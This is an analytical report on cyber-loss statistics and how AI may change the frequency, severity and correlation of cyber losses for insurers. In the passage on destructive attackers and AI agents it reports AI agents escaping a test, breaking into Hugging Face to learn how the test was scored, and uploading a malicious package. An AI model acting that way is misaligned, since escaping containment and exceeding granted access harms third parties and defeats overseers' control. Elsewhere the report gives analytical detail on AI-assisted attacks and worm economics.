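Most samples contain too few of the largest losses, so the observed average usually understates the expected loss. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) proposes a correction for losses whose upper limit is far above any recorded loss. The mean of such losses appears infinite, but the limit makes it finite. Taleb and Cirillo call this true mean the "shadow mean" because it is not directly visible in the data.

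To calculate it, they convert each loss Y into a value Z that has no upper limit:

Z = L − H ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)],

where L is the smallest possible loss and H the largest. For losses far below H, Z is almost the same as Y, so the two have nearly identical tails over the range that anyone has observed. An analyst fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest values of Z and then converts the result back into a distribution for Y, which has a finite mean.

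If losses start at $1 million, with an α of 0.65 and a maximum of $100 billion, the shadow mean is about $141 million. Only one loss in 100 exceeds $1.2 billion, but these large losses contribute about 86% of the mean. An analyst with 50 records has a 60% chance of seeing none of these large losses. The average of the records would then typically be $20 million or less.

The method still needs a value for H, and with an α this low the mean depends heavily on it. Taleb and Cirillo suggest a firm's market value as the limit on its operational losses, but a cyberattack on many firms has no obvious equivalent. The data may not reveal a limit either. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025) notes that analysts do not always know whether their losses come from a distribution with an upper limit. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), which applies the same approach to pandemics,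 goes further and says that no model can distinguish a very high limit from no limit when all observations lie far below the limit.

Variance is even less reliable than the average. In the information-sector data, the $5 billion loss accounts for about 98% of the variance. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) estimates that the shadow standard deviation of war casualties is about three times the observed one. It recommends other measures of spread, such as the average distance from the mean.

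When the true variance is infinite, the observed variance is still finite, but it tends to grow as records accumulate. With an α of 1.3, ten times as many losses typically give an observed standard deviation almost twice as large. A growing database could therefore make cyber risk look more volatile even if the risk had not changed. A fall in α from 1.6 to 1.3 would not show up in the true variance, which is infinite at both values.

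### When pooling stops working

Insurance normally works because independent losses partly cancel out. This can fail when losses have an infinite mean. Suppose n firms agree to share their losses equally, so that each pays 1/n of every loss. For one loss to cost each firm more than x, it must be larger than nx, which in a power-law tail is n^α times less likely than a loss larger than x. But each firm is now exposed to n losses instead of one. Far out in the tail, sharing therefore multiplies the chance that a firm pays more than x by about

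n^(1−α).

With 100 firms, an α of 1.3 cuts the chance to about a quarter of what it was, while an α of 0.65 raises it about fivefold.

Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved a stronger result for independent Pareto losses with an α of 1 or less. Sharing losses raises each firm's chance of losing more than any given amount above the minimum loss, not just very large amounts. For example, if two firms have losses that start at $1 million with an α of 0.5, each has a 10% chance of losing more than $100 million alone. If they split their losses equally, each has a 14% chance. Sharing makes each firm's payments smaller but more frequent, and with such a heavy tail the higher frequency matters more.

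A shared cause does not necessarily remove this penalty. *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean* (Miao, Chen and Li, 2026) models each firm's loss as R × Yᵢ, where R is a shock that affects everyone and Yᵢ is the firm's own exposure to it. If R follows a Pareto distribution with an α of 1 or less and is independent of the exposures, the VaR of the combined losses is at least as large as the sum of the separate VaRs. This holds at every probability level and for any pattern of exposures, but not for every kind of positive dependence between losses.

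Stronger dependence between losses usually makes extreme total losses more likely, but it can also make them less likely. Chen and Wang cite a result for one family of models in which stronger dependence makes the tail of the total loss heavier if the mean loss is finite, but lighter if it is infinite. An insurer therefore needs to know whether its mean loss is finite before it can say whether stronger dependence makes its worst years worse.

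*On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean* (2025) argues that these results depend on a change in what counts as risk. Pooling usually lowers risk in the sense that it brings outcomes closer to the mean. If the mean is infinite, moving closer to it means losing more, so the usual definition no longer matches what people want to avoid. The objection clarifies the result, but an insurer with fixed capital is still more likely to run out of money.

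Real losses have a maximum, so pooling cannot make every outcome worse. But *Further Developments on Stochastic Dominance for Convex Combinations of Infinite-Mean Random Variables* (2025) shows that a more diversified portfolio can still be worse over a wide range of losses if the maximum is high enough. If each of the two firms could lose at most $10 billion, then for any amount from just above $1 million up to $5 billion, sharing would still raise each firm's chance of paying more than that amount, and it would protect them only against larger amounts.

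For an insurer, the maximum is much lower. Gen Re's $2 million limit gives each claim a finite mean and variance, even if the victims' own losses have an infinite mean. Pooling therefore works well as long as the claims are independent, but the limit does not protect the insurer from one event that triggers thousands of claims. Taleb and Cirillo make the same point about reinsurers, which cap each contract but may hold many contracts exposed to the same source of risk.

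## How could AI change ordinary and extreme losses?

AI could make cyber losses more frequent, larger or more correlated, or it could make the yearly rate harder to predict. The effect depends on what attackers and defenders use AI for. Fraud and routine break-ins happen every day, so insurers and security firms can already see some of AI's effect on them. Extreme losses are rare, and the case that AI will increase them rests mainly on tests of models, counts of software flaws and the reasoning of financial authorities.

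### Phishing, impersonation and payment fraud

*AI Is Changing Cybercrime* (Woods, 2026) describes a fraud that the insurer Coalition handled as a claim. In 2026 an employee joined a video call with a deepfake (an AI-generated imitation) of the chief executive of their company's parent organisation. The fake executive described a confidential acquisition in Asia. The employee signed a fake non-disclosure agreement, checked the payment details with a fictitious law firm and sent $190,000 to a bank account in Hong Kong. The deception was elaborate, but the loss was smaller than Coalition's average ransomware claim.

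AI probably affects the number of frauds more than their size. In one common type, a criminal breaks into an employee's email account and uses it to redirect payments. The criminal has to write convincing messages, steal a password, enter the inbox and search it for valuable information. Woods argues that AI can increasingly automate all of this, so attacks that once took too much work become worthwhile.

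EvilTokens, a phishing service that appeared in February 2026, worked on this principle. It used the messaging app Telegram to sell do-it-yourself kits for attacking Microsoft Outlook accounts, according to Roberts (2026) in *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'*. Microsoft and Coinbase announced in September that they had taken it down. By then it had compromised 12,000 inboxes at 10,000 organisations, according to Waqas (2026) in *Microsoft Disrupts AI-Powered EvilTokens Service Linked to 12,000 Hacked Inboxes*. That is an average of 1.2 inboxes per organisation, so the service caused thousands of separate break-ins rather than one large one. Services like this can still make the yearly claim rate less predictable, because many criminals gain or lose the same tool at once.

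Coalition's *How AI is Impacting Cyber Risks* (2026) examines claims from more than 110,000 policyholders. Woods reports that email-compromise claims became 30% more frequent in late 2025 and kept rising in 2026, and sees growing evidence that automation contributed. EvilTokens did not exist when the rise began, so it cannot explain the start. In November, Underhill (2026), in *Coalition*, reported Coalition's warning that more frequent email compromise and fraud could raise claims and premiums.

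Email fraud is common enough for a change in its frequency to move the average cyber loss. In 2025 it cost US victims more than seven times as much as ransomware, data breaches and stolen intellectual property combined, according to an analysis of FBI data reported in Insurance Business' *Business email fraud drives bulk of US cybercrime losses* (2026). At that ratio, a 30% rise in email fraud losses would raise the total for all four crimes by about 26% if the other losses stayed the same. The true effect would be smaller, because the FBI's ransomware figures have traditionally left out lost business and recovery costs.

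The bank BNY expects AI to raise severity instead. Its *AI and Payments Fraud* describes a shift from mass phishing to fewer, costlier attacks, in which criminals use fake identities and cloned voices to take large sums from a single company. The deepfake call fits that description, but Coalition's wider figures for 2025 do not. In its *Bank Impersonation* (2026), claims for fraudulent transfers were 18% less frequent than a year earlier and 14% smaller on average.

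### Break-ins by less skilled criminals

AI is unusually well suited to breaking into a company's network. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Mythos moment*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) bulletin, that an attack follows a known sequence of steps. Each step produces output a model can read, such as a log or an error message, which shows immediately whether the step worked.

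A full attack uses about 100 million tokens, the units of text that models process. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that this would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Claude Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much with other leading models of mid-2026, and $50 to $100 with the cheapest ones.

Cheaper attempts make smaller victims worth attacking. If one attempt in 20 succeeds and each attempt costs $10,000, a criminal must take more than $200,000 from each victim to make a profit. If each attempt costs $100, anything above $2,000 is enough. Losses would become more frequent, but their average size could fall as criminals turned to smaller firms.

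Munich Re expects more frequent attacks for similar reasons. It says AI lowers the barriers to entry, and that criminal groups already offer ransomware packages with AI tools and tutorials. It also expects that AI agents will not fully replace people, and thinks some of the current discussion is hype. These reasons support higher frequency better than stable severity, because a novice with a capable model might do as much damage as an expert. Munich Re also limits its forecast to the near term.

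Criminals have begun to use AI agents that can carry out an intrusion from start to finish, but the most successful groups seem slow to adopt them. *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools* (BushidoToken, 2026), a blog post by an analyst who tracks ransomware daily, reports that newer and smaller groups are experimenting with these agents, while criminals who work with established operations such as Akira and Qilin are "conspicuously absent". One newcomer, WhiteArmor, ran its AI tool from servers linked to its own public website, a mistake that helps investigators trace the group.

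Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026), from the security arm of the insurer Beazley, describes an intrusion carried out mostly by AI agents. Using only known techniques, the agents tried several flaws until one gave them access, then moved through the network and stole data, keeping notes and coordinating with one another. Ransomware incidents reported to the firm rose by 38% in the third quarter of 2026, but AI agents are unlikely to explain most of that increase if the leading ransomware groups do not yet use them.

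### Automated defence and repair

Defenders can run the same models on their own code. Aldasoro and colleagues show that the number of security flaws fixed each month in the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Microsoft released more than 900 fixes in September 2026, compared with its usual 50 to 150 a month, according to Beazley Security. Fixes make successful attacks less frequent, and fixes to widely used software also make it less likely that many firms suffer losses together.

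Aldasoro and colleagues leave open whether the faster pace of repair will last. If AI can find only a limited number of flaws, a few years of intense work could leave software much safer. If each new model finds flaws that the previous one missed, defenders will have to keep up that pace indefinitely.

Finding flaws has also proved easier than fixing them. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). Only about 4% therefore had a recorded fix, and a fix protects only users who install it.

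Costs may also favour attackers, because a defender must protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. Aldasoro and colleagues add that a firm that finds a flaw in shared software pays for the search, but every other user benefits. Firms may therefore spend too little on finding the flaws that could harm many of them at once. If so, AI will reduce ordinary losses more than extreme ones.

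The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short to medium term. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) points to old systems, slow suppliers and rules that require banks to test changes before making them. Smaller institutions face a heavier burden because some defence costs don't depend on an institution's size.

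The ESRB thinks AI will probably benefit defence more than attack in the long run, as earlier technologies did. If so, claims might rise for several years before falling. If Gen Re's book had 300 claims a year for five years and 100 a year for the next five, the ten-year average would still be 200 a year. A premium based on that average would be too low at first and too high later.

### Flaws in software that many firms share

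The main argument that AI could increase extreme losses concerns serious flaws in widely used software, which used to take skilled specialists a long time to find. If AI reduces the time and skill needed, attackers can find more of these flaws and use each one against every organisation that runs the software. The ESRB notes that financial institutions often use the same or very similar technology, so one flaw could lead to a cluster of successful attacks. A flaw at a supplier could affect a large part of the financial system, depending on the supplier's market share.

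The IMF similarly argues that AI makes attackers more likely to discover and target weaknesses in widely used systems at the same time, and that extreme losses could then cause funding strains and raise doubts about solvency. Adrian and colleagues warn of a larger "blast radius", the scope of the damage from one breach. The damage may also extend beyond finance. CoinGeek's *IMF warns of financial risks as AI boosts cyberattacks* reports the IMF's point that banks share digital foundations with energy, telecommunications and public services.

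More attacks that hit many policyholders at once would make their losses more correlated, but would also raise the expected loss unless they replaced separate attacks. For example, if the annual chance of a $1 billion attack on Gen Re's policyholders rose from 1% to 2% and ordinary claims did not change, the expected loss would rise by $10 million a year.

Beazley Security's figures allow a rough test of whether attacks through software flaws are replacing other attacks. Among ransomware cases where investigators could tell how the attackers got in, the share that began with an exploited internet-facing service rose from 14% to 28% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the share that began with stolen credentials fell from 67% to 47%.

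If those cases are typical, the 38% rise in total incidents means that break-ins through software flaws nearly tripled, adding to those through stolen credentials, which barely changed. This is only one quarter of one firm's cases, and the victims may not have shared the same flaw.

Analysts also disagree about how much AI has improved the search for flaws. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that the ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. On that evidence, the more immediate danger would come from known flaws that many organisations have not yet fixed.

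### Vulnerability counts in 2026

A vulnerability is a software flaw that could let an attacker in. Aldasoro and colleagues count about seven new critical vulnerabilities a day from 2018 to 2021, ten a day from 2022 to 2025, and almost 20 a day in April and early May 2026. They caution that growth in the software industry and in security research also raises the count.

In July, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported a revised forecast of about 66,000 recorded security flaws (CVEs) for the year. By mid-November the count had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

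Attackers exploit only a small share of these vulnerabilities, and Clubic reported that the share had stayed near 1.4%. VulnCheck calculates this share by dividing the number of vulnerabilities first known to be exploited in a period by the number published in that period. With twice as many vulnerabilities published, a steady share implies that twice as many are exploited.

However, the share has fallen since 2025, so the implied increase is smaller. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts it at 1.9% in the first half of 2025 and 1.4% a year later. At 1.4%, a total of 100,000 would mean about 1,400 newly exploited vulnerabilities by mid-November 2026, nearly 60% more than the 884 VulnCheck (2026) recorded in all of 2025.

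Most of that increase would have come after June. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the number of newly exploited vulnerabilities rose by only 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number published rose by 45%. Exploitation can follow publication by months or years, so the number exploited may still catch up.

Attackers do not seem especially likely to exploit the vulnerabilities that AI finds. Of the 1,061 vulnerabilities that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings through Project Glasswing, but only 126 had been published as vulnerabilities when Garrity wrote, and attackers had exploited one. He concludes that AI's impact so far is "real but modest" and that the evidence does not yet justify the alarm.

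These counts are a better guide to ordinary losses than to extreme ones. A third of the vulnerabilities newly exploited in the first half of 2026 were in content management systems, which run websites, and many of those were in add-ons for WordPress. A flaw in an obscure add-on counts as much as a flaw in Windows. WannaCry and NotPetya spread through the same Windows flaw, which would count only once.

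### Less time to install fixes

Defenders have traditionally had time to fix flaws before attackers could exploit them. A researcher who finds a serious flaw often gives the software's maker up to 90 days to prepare a fix, or patch, before making the flaw public. Attackers then needed more time to turn the published information into a working attack. The ESRB warns that AI can compress this process into much less than a day. Patches also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

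Attacks that come sooner after a patch is released reach more firms that haven't installed it. Suppose 4,000 of Gen Re's policyholders use the same program, and every two weeks half of those still unprotected install the patch. An attack four weeks after the release would reach 1,000 of them and cost $250 million, at $250,000 each. An attack after one day would reach about 3,800 and cost $950 million. The number of attacks is the same, but the cost of the shared event almost quadruples. To bring the cost of the one-day attack down to $250 million, half of the firms still unprotected would have to install the patch every 12 hours.

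Data on actual attacks show a smaller change. Garrity found that the median time from a vulnerability's publication to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But attackers exploited about 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication, roughly as many as in earlier years, so the drop in the median came mainly from vulnerabilities exploited after the first month. The share of exploited vulnerabilities that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%.

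Unpatched software is becoming the leading way into victims' systems in many incidents, according to *When machines attack* (2026), a paper from the BIS's Financial Stability Institute. Stolen credentials were still the most common way in among Beazley Security's ransomware cases, but their lead over unpatched software narrowed sharply in the third quarter.

Hurried patching can also cause losses, because installing a patch without enough testing risks an outage. Testing for longer leaves companies exposed to attack in the meantime. The ESRB expects more accidental outages as a result, and cites the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 as an example of how widely an outage can spread. Faster patching could therefore reduce losses from attacks while making it more likely that one bad update disables thousands of firms.

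### Dependence on a few AI and cloud providers

As businesses build AI into their work, AI suppliers become another possible cause of shared losses. *When machines attack* warns that one provider's disruption or policy decision could cascade across companies and countries. In July 2026, for example, the ESRB reported that Anthropic had revoked access to its latest models, citing US export controls. If banks rely on the same model to find flaws or detect intrusions, they could all lose part of their defence on the same day.

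Few companies supply the leading models, and the ESRB says all but one of the main providers used by the EU's financial sector have their headquarters outside the EU. Having so few suppliers makes it harder for an insurer to balance its policyholders across AI providers, as Lopez and Nkameni recommend for cloud services. Munich Re also says insurers may need to adapt their accumulation models as reliance on the same cloud providers and office software grows.

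AI products are also targets. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck identified 28 newly exploited vulnerabilities in them. Attackers who broke into Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, stole login details, installed programs that mine cryptocurrency and tried to move further into the network. Those are ordinary crimes, but a flaw in a tool that many companies use to connect their AI systems could affect all those companies at once.

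Some insurers consider the accumulation risk from AI low for now. Williamson at Everest, for example, regards an AI-assisted takedown of Microsoft's Azure cloud as far outside the plausible tail. Reliance on a few large providers makes a shared loss possible, but its likelihood also depends on how well those providers defend themselves, and they can afford better defences than most of their customers.

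### Destructive attackers and AI agents

Most criminals want a ransom, so they have a reason to let their victims recover, but a government or political group that wants to cause damage has no such reason. NotPetya, which several governments attributed to the Russian military, displayed a ransom demand, but paying it could not restore the files. Attacks of that kind used to require the staff and budget of a state.

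AI reduces those requirements. Aldasoro and colleagues report that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each took over an entire simulated company network in some attempts. By December 2026, newer OpenAI models had taken over a harder network in every completed run. The ESRB expects many more attackers to be able to threaten financial institutions.

If some attackers who use AI want destruction more than money, extreme losses will become more frequent. The evidence for this comes mostly from tests and expert judgement, such as GovAI's survey on AI-enabled worms. An attacker would still need a way to spread the damage across many real networks before defenders reacted.

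AI agents can also cause harm even when no criminals are involved. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

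For insurers, these incidents add a source of loss that does not depend on criminals' motives or numbers. Hundreds of agents running on the same model can make the same mistake at once, and a malicious package in a public repository can reach organisations outside the test. But the incidents happened while developers were testing their models' hacking ability, so they are a poor guide to how often agents doing ordinary office work would cause such harm.

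It is also unclear who would pay. According to an industry report cited in *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers* (Recamara, 2026), most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that were not designed for autonomous systems.

### What a stable average would require

The table sets out what each mechanism mainly changes. Several of them would raise the average as well as the tail.

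| Mechanism | Main effect on losses | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated phishing and email fraud | Higher frequency | Moderate: more email-compromise claims at Coalition, but AI's share of the rise is unknown |
| Deepfake impersonation | Higher severity | Weak: individual cases |
| Cheaper break-ins | Higher frequency, possibly lower average severity | Moderate: smaller groups use AI agents, but leading ones do not appear to |
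| Automated code review and patching | Lower frequency and correlation | Strong for flaws found, weak for losses prevented |
| More known flaws in shared software | Higher correlation | Strong for the number of flaws, weak for the losses they cause |
| Faster attacks after disclosure | More victims in each shared event | Mixed: a shorter median time, but no more attacks in the first month |
| Dependence on a few providers | Higher correlation | Strong for cloud services, mostly reasoning for AI providers |
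| Destructive attackers with new abilities | More frequent extreme events | Model tests and expert judgement |
| Agents that enter real systems | Higher frequency, possibly higher correlation | A few incidents during tests |
| Uncertainty over whether attackers or defenders gain more | A less predictable yearly rate | Expert judgement |

The average loss could stay the same if defence offset the growth in ordinary attacks. Suppose Gen Re's 200 annual claims come from 10,000 attempted attacks, of which 2% succeed. If AI doubled the number of attempts, defenders would have to halve the success rate to 1% to keep the expected loss at $50 million. If they reduced it only to 1.2%, there would be 240 claims and the expected loss would rise to $60 million. At 0.8%, the expected loss would fall to $40 million.

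Small differences also add up over time. If attempts grow by 30% a year and the success rate falls by 20% a year, claims will be 22% higher after five years. If the success rate falls by 25% a year instead, claims will be 12% lower.

Attack and defence respond to each other, so a balance between them need not be a coincidence. When ordinary losses rise, companies spend more on security and insurers demand better protection from their customers. When losses fall, some of that effort becomes harder to justify. This could keep ordinary losses within a fairly narrow range, which is consistent with Woods's finding that the overall frequency of claims was fairly stable from 2022 to 2025. The same process works poorly for rare shared losses, because companies and insurers get little warning that their defences are too weak until a large event happens.

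The other way is for losses to move from many small events to a few large ones. BNY's account of payment fraud describes such a shift. If 100 frauds a year of $100,000 each became 20 of $500,000 each, the expected annual loss would stay at $10 million, but the standard deviation would rise from $1 million to about $2.2 million. An insurer's results would vary more from year to year, but the shift would not create a catastrophe.

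Attacks through shared flaws would have to replace separate attacks for catastrophes to become more likely while the average loss stayed the same. Beazley Security's ransomware figures for the third quarter of 2026 do not show this replacement, since break-ins through software flaws increased while those through stolen credentials stayed about the same.

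## What do risk models of AI-assisted attacks predict?

Halstead and Righetti point out that few published risk models explain how AI's hacking abilities turn into harm. Their study estimates how much AI could increase the damage from computer worms. Nine models from the research organisation SaferAI cover a wider range of attacks, many of them routine. Both projects predict higher average losses, and the worm study also predicts more frequent catastrophes. Neither can show whether AI makes separate victims' losses more correlated. A third paper proposes a way to estimate losses from events that have never happened.

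### Why worms are hard to build

Halstead and Righetti study self-spreading programs, or worms, that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many machines, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. They argue that the hardest part of building one is the "elite exploit", code that breaks into a system without the user clicking on anything. The exploit must also let the attacker run any program, give at least an administrator's control, and work on more than 10 million systems. A worm that relies on people opening attachments spreads more slowly, which gives defenders time to warn people. A worm without high privileges may be unable to destroy backups.

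The 2017 leak of EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows, provides a natural experiment. Analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly spent almost a year finding the flaw and writing the exploit. They used it secretly for at least five years. On 14 April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published it. North Korea's WannaCry worm used it on 12 May, and Russia's NotPetya used it on 27 June. These are the only major worm attacks since 2009 in Johansmeyer's record of cyber catastrophes.

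Prices also suggest that such exploits are scarce. Brokers who resell exploits to governments pay $1 million to $7 million for one of this quality, while the ransomware that a worm delivers sells for about $1,000. Halstead and Righetti estimate that EternalBlue cost between $100,000 and $1 million to develop, mostly in salaries.

The natural experiment has another possible explanation. Russia, and perhaps North Korea, may already have had similar exploits but saved them for spying, because using one in a worm reveals it to everyone. If so, the leak let them release worms without exposing their own secret exploits, rather than giving them a technical ability they lacked. AI could have the same effect by making exploits plentiful.

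The other steps are not easy either. Anyone could download EternalBlue, but no individual or criminal group used it for a worm as damaging as WannaCry before most systems had the patch. Even WannaCry, the work of state hackers, contained many errors.

Many people would probably release a worm if they could. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of machines. Halstead and Righetti distrust the damage figures for those years but think the later decline in attacks was real, because Microsoft and others introduced email filters and automatic patching. If individuals stopped launching worms because better defences made it too difficult, AI could bring those attacks back by making it easier.

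### What worms have cost and could cost

The best estimate of NotPetya's losses comes from an academic study by Crosignani and colleagues, who counted $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies outside Ukraine and a $7.3 billion fall in revenue among those companies' customers. The total could be too high, because competitors may have gained some of the lost sales, or too low, because it leaves out companies in Ukraine, where about 75% of the infections occurred. Halstead and Righetti settle on roughly $10 billion. A cruder method, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about lost national income, gives only $2.6 billion.

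They estimate that WannaCry caused $1 billion to $4 billion in losses. They extrapolate the lower figure from losses at England's National Health Service. For the upper figure, they assume that each of about 230,000 infected machines cost as much as a machine infected by NotPetya, roughly $17,000.

Both worms could have done far more damage. WannaCry checked for a certain web address, and it largely stopped encrypting files when a researcher registered that address seven hours into the attack. Until then, the number of infections had been doubling about every 1.2 hours. At that rate, another 12 hours would have brought it to about 250 million machines and the damage to $2.2 trillion. Halstead and Righetti consider this estimate far too high, because defenders would have disconnected systems and the worm would have run out of new targets. Damage also grows more slowly than infections, since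 a company may have to close once a tenth of its computers fail.

They estimate that a worst-case version of either worm in 2017 would have cost on the order of $100 billion. In scenarios from Lloyd's, ransomware spreads by email through 250,000 to 613,000 companies and costs $85 billion to $193 billion. Security has improved since 2017, so they use $150 billion as a rough upper limit for a worm today.

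Exponential spread helps to explain why worm losses are heavy-tailed. Suppose a worm starts with x₀ infections and grows at a rate g per hour, while defenders have a constant chance h per hour of stopping it. The chance that it infects more than x machines is then

(x₀/x)^(h/g),

which is a power law with a tail index α of h/g. With WannaCry's doubling time and an average of two hours before defenders stop the worm, α is about 0.87. If AI made the worm spread twice as fast, α would fall to 0.43. If AI halved the response time instead, α would rise to 1.7. This simple model ignores the limited number of vulnerable machines, but it shows how AI could change the shape of the tail as well as the number of attacks.

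### From capability to expected damage

The risk model in the worm study leaves this possibility out. It divides potential attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class i, it multiplies the chance that the class can build a worm by the chance that at least one member would release it, which gives the yearly chance of an attack, pᵢ. The expected damage from the first major worm of the year is

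[1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)] × damage per attack.

In the model, AI changes the chance of an attack but not the damage per attack. If AI triples the chance of at least one attack, it also triples the expected damage and the chance that the first worm costs more than any given amount. AI therefore cannot make extreme losses more likely in this model without also raising the average loss.

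The inputs are highly uncertain. Multiplying the median estimates for each class gives a yearly chance of an attack without further AI progress. That chance is about 4% using the authors' figures, 26% using those of the forecasters they surveyed and 38% using the experts'. The historical rate is about 13% a year, or two attacks in 16 years. The three groups disagree mostly about whether attackers would be willing to act. For example, the authors estimate a 4% chance that some experienced ten-person group would release a worm if it could, while the median expert estimates 60% and the median forecaster 90%.

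The predicted risk also depends heavily on whether AI helps with the rest of the worm. Halstead and Righetti give individual professional hackers an 8% chance of managing the other steps. If AI gave this group a 25% chance of developing an elite exploit and changed nothing else, the yearly chance of an attack would rise from about 4% to 6%. If AI also handled the other steps, it would rise to about 25%. Halstead and Righetti think a model good enough to write elite exploits might well be able to write the worm too.

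The model also treats all members of a class as if they had the same abilities. Survey respondents estimated that there are 10,000 to 100,000 individual professional hackers. If 25% of 10,000 people could write the exploit and 8% of those could finish the worm, 200 people could do both, and the risk would depend on whether any of them wanted to. The model instead gives a 2% chance that the whole class is capable. The paper says that a separate term for the number of actors might have been better.

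In the model, AI help raises expected damage by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The upper end of each 90% interval for expected damage is 10 to 100 times the lower end.

### What experts and forecasters expected

Halstead and Righetti also asked people to estimate the overall risk directly, in a survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute. The first wave, in July and August 2025, had 21 respondents, eight of them experts in cybersecurity and AI and 13 "superforecasters", who had scored highly in forecasting tournaments. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 17 respondents, only four of them experts. The experts were a convenience sample, and some had commented on drafts of the study. Respondents read a 16-page version of the study that left out Halstead and Righetti's probabilities, so their agreement that exploits are the bottleneck is not fully independent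 evidence.

Respondents compared a world without further AI progress to one that meets a condition called Elite Exploit Uplift, in which AI enables 25% of moderately skilled individual hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. In the default scenario, anyone can download the AI model and run it without safeguards.

| Median estimate for 2026 | Without further AI progress | With Elite Exploit Uplift |
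|---|---|---|
| Experts: chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion | About 12% | 41% |
| Superforecasters: chance of such a worm | About 5% | 15% |
| Experts: expected yearly damage from all data-damaging worms | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Superforecasters: expected yearly damage | $10 billion | $33 billion |

These answers imply more frequent catastrophes but not costlier ones. If worms strike independently, the rise in the experts' chance of at least one worm, from 12% to 41%, implies that worms become about 4.2 times as frequent on average. The experts' expected damage rises 4.5-fold. For the superforecasters, the two increases are 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold. More frequent worms of the same average cost could therefore explain nearly all of the extra damage. Some respondents expected less skilled attackers to cause massive damage by accident, but the medians show little sign of this.

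Expected damage also depends heavily on events that respondents considered very unlikely. Even without further AI progress, the median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that worms would cost between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in 2026. That chance alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected yearly loss. The respondents' totals without AI progress are about ten times the historical average of roughly $1 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti find these totals implausible for that reason and give more weight to their other estimates.

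The extra damage is small compared with the total cost of cybercrime, which GovAI estimates at about $500 billion a year. The risk model's increase of $1 billion to $10 billion would add at most 2% to that total, and the increase based on the survey medians would add 5% to 10%. AI could therefore triple the chance of a $10 billion worm while barely changing the average cost of cybercrime, which fits the looser reading of the variance claim. On the risk model's figures, a 2% fall in ordinary losses would offset the increase and so meet even the strict reading.

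The experts' median date for AI reaching this level is 2031 in one part of the study and 2032 in another, and the superforecasters' is given as both 2029 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti write that these forecasts "now appear conservative", because they predate Claude Mythos Preview. In one test, that model produced 181 working exploits for flaws in Firefox, while an earlier Claude model had produced two in several hundred attempts. It also built an exploit for the operating system FreeBSD that met every condition for an elite exploit except reach, since few systems run FreeBSD. Halstead and Righetti find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model of this class, without safeguards, would meet their condition.

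### SaferAI's nine attack scenarios

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, cover a much wider range of attacks for SaferAI. Their nine scenarios include phishing by amateurs, data theft, the sale of stolen logins, floods of traffic that disable websites, and espionage by leading states. Ransomware and sabotage of infrastructure each have two scenarios, one for small targets and one for large. In each scenario,

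expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack.

Small changes in these factors multiply. In Gen Re's example, 1,000 criminals making ten attempts each, with a 2% success rate and a $250,000 loss per success, produce an expected loss of $50 million. If AI raised each of the four factors by 20%, it would more than double, to about $104 million.

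An attacker must succeed at every step, such as getting into the network, running malicious code and moving to other machines, so the attack's chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. If there are five steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the attack works 33% of the time. Raising each chance to 90% increases this to 59%.

Murray and colleagues link these factors to AI through a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead into it. The network starts from scores on two sets of hacking tests, Cybench, which has 40 competition-style puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. Estimators judge how an attacker's chances would change if AI could solve tests up to a given difficulty. Monte Carlo sampling then draws values for all the factors many times, using one estimator's answers at a time, to produce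 a range for the expected yearly harm.

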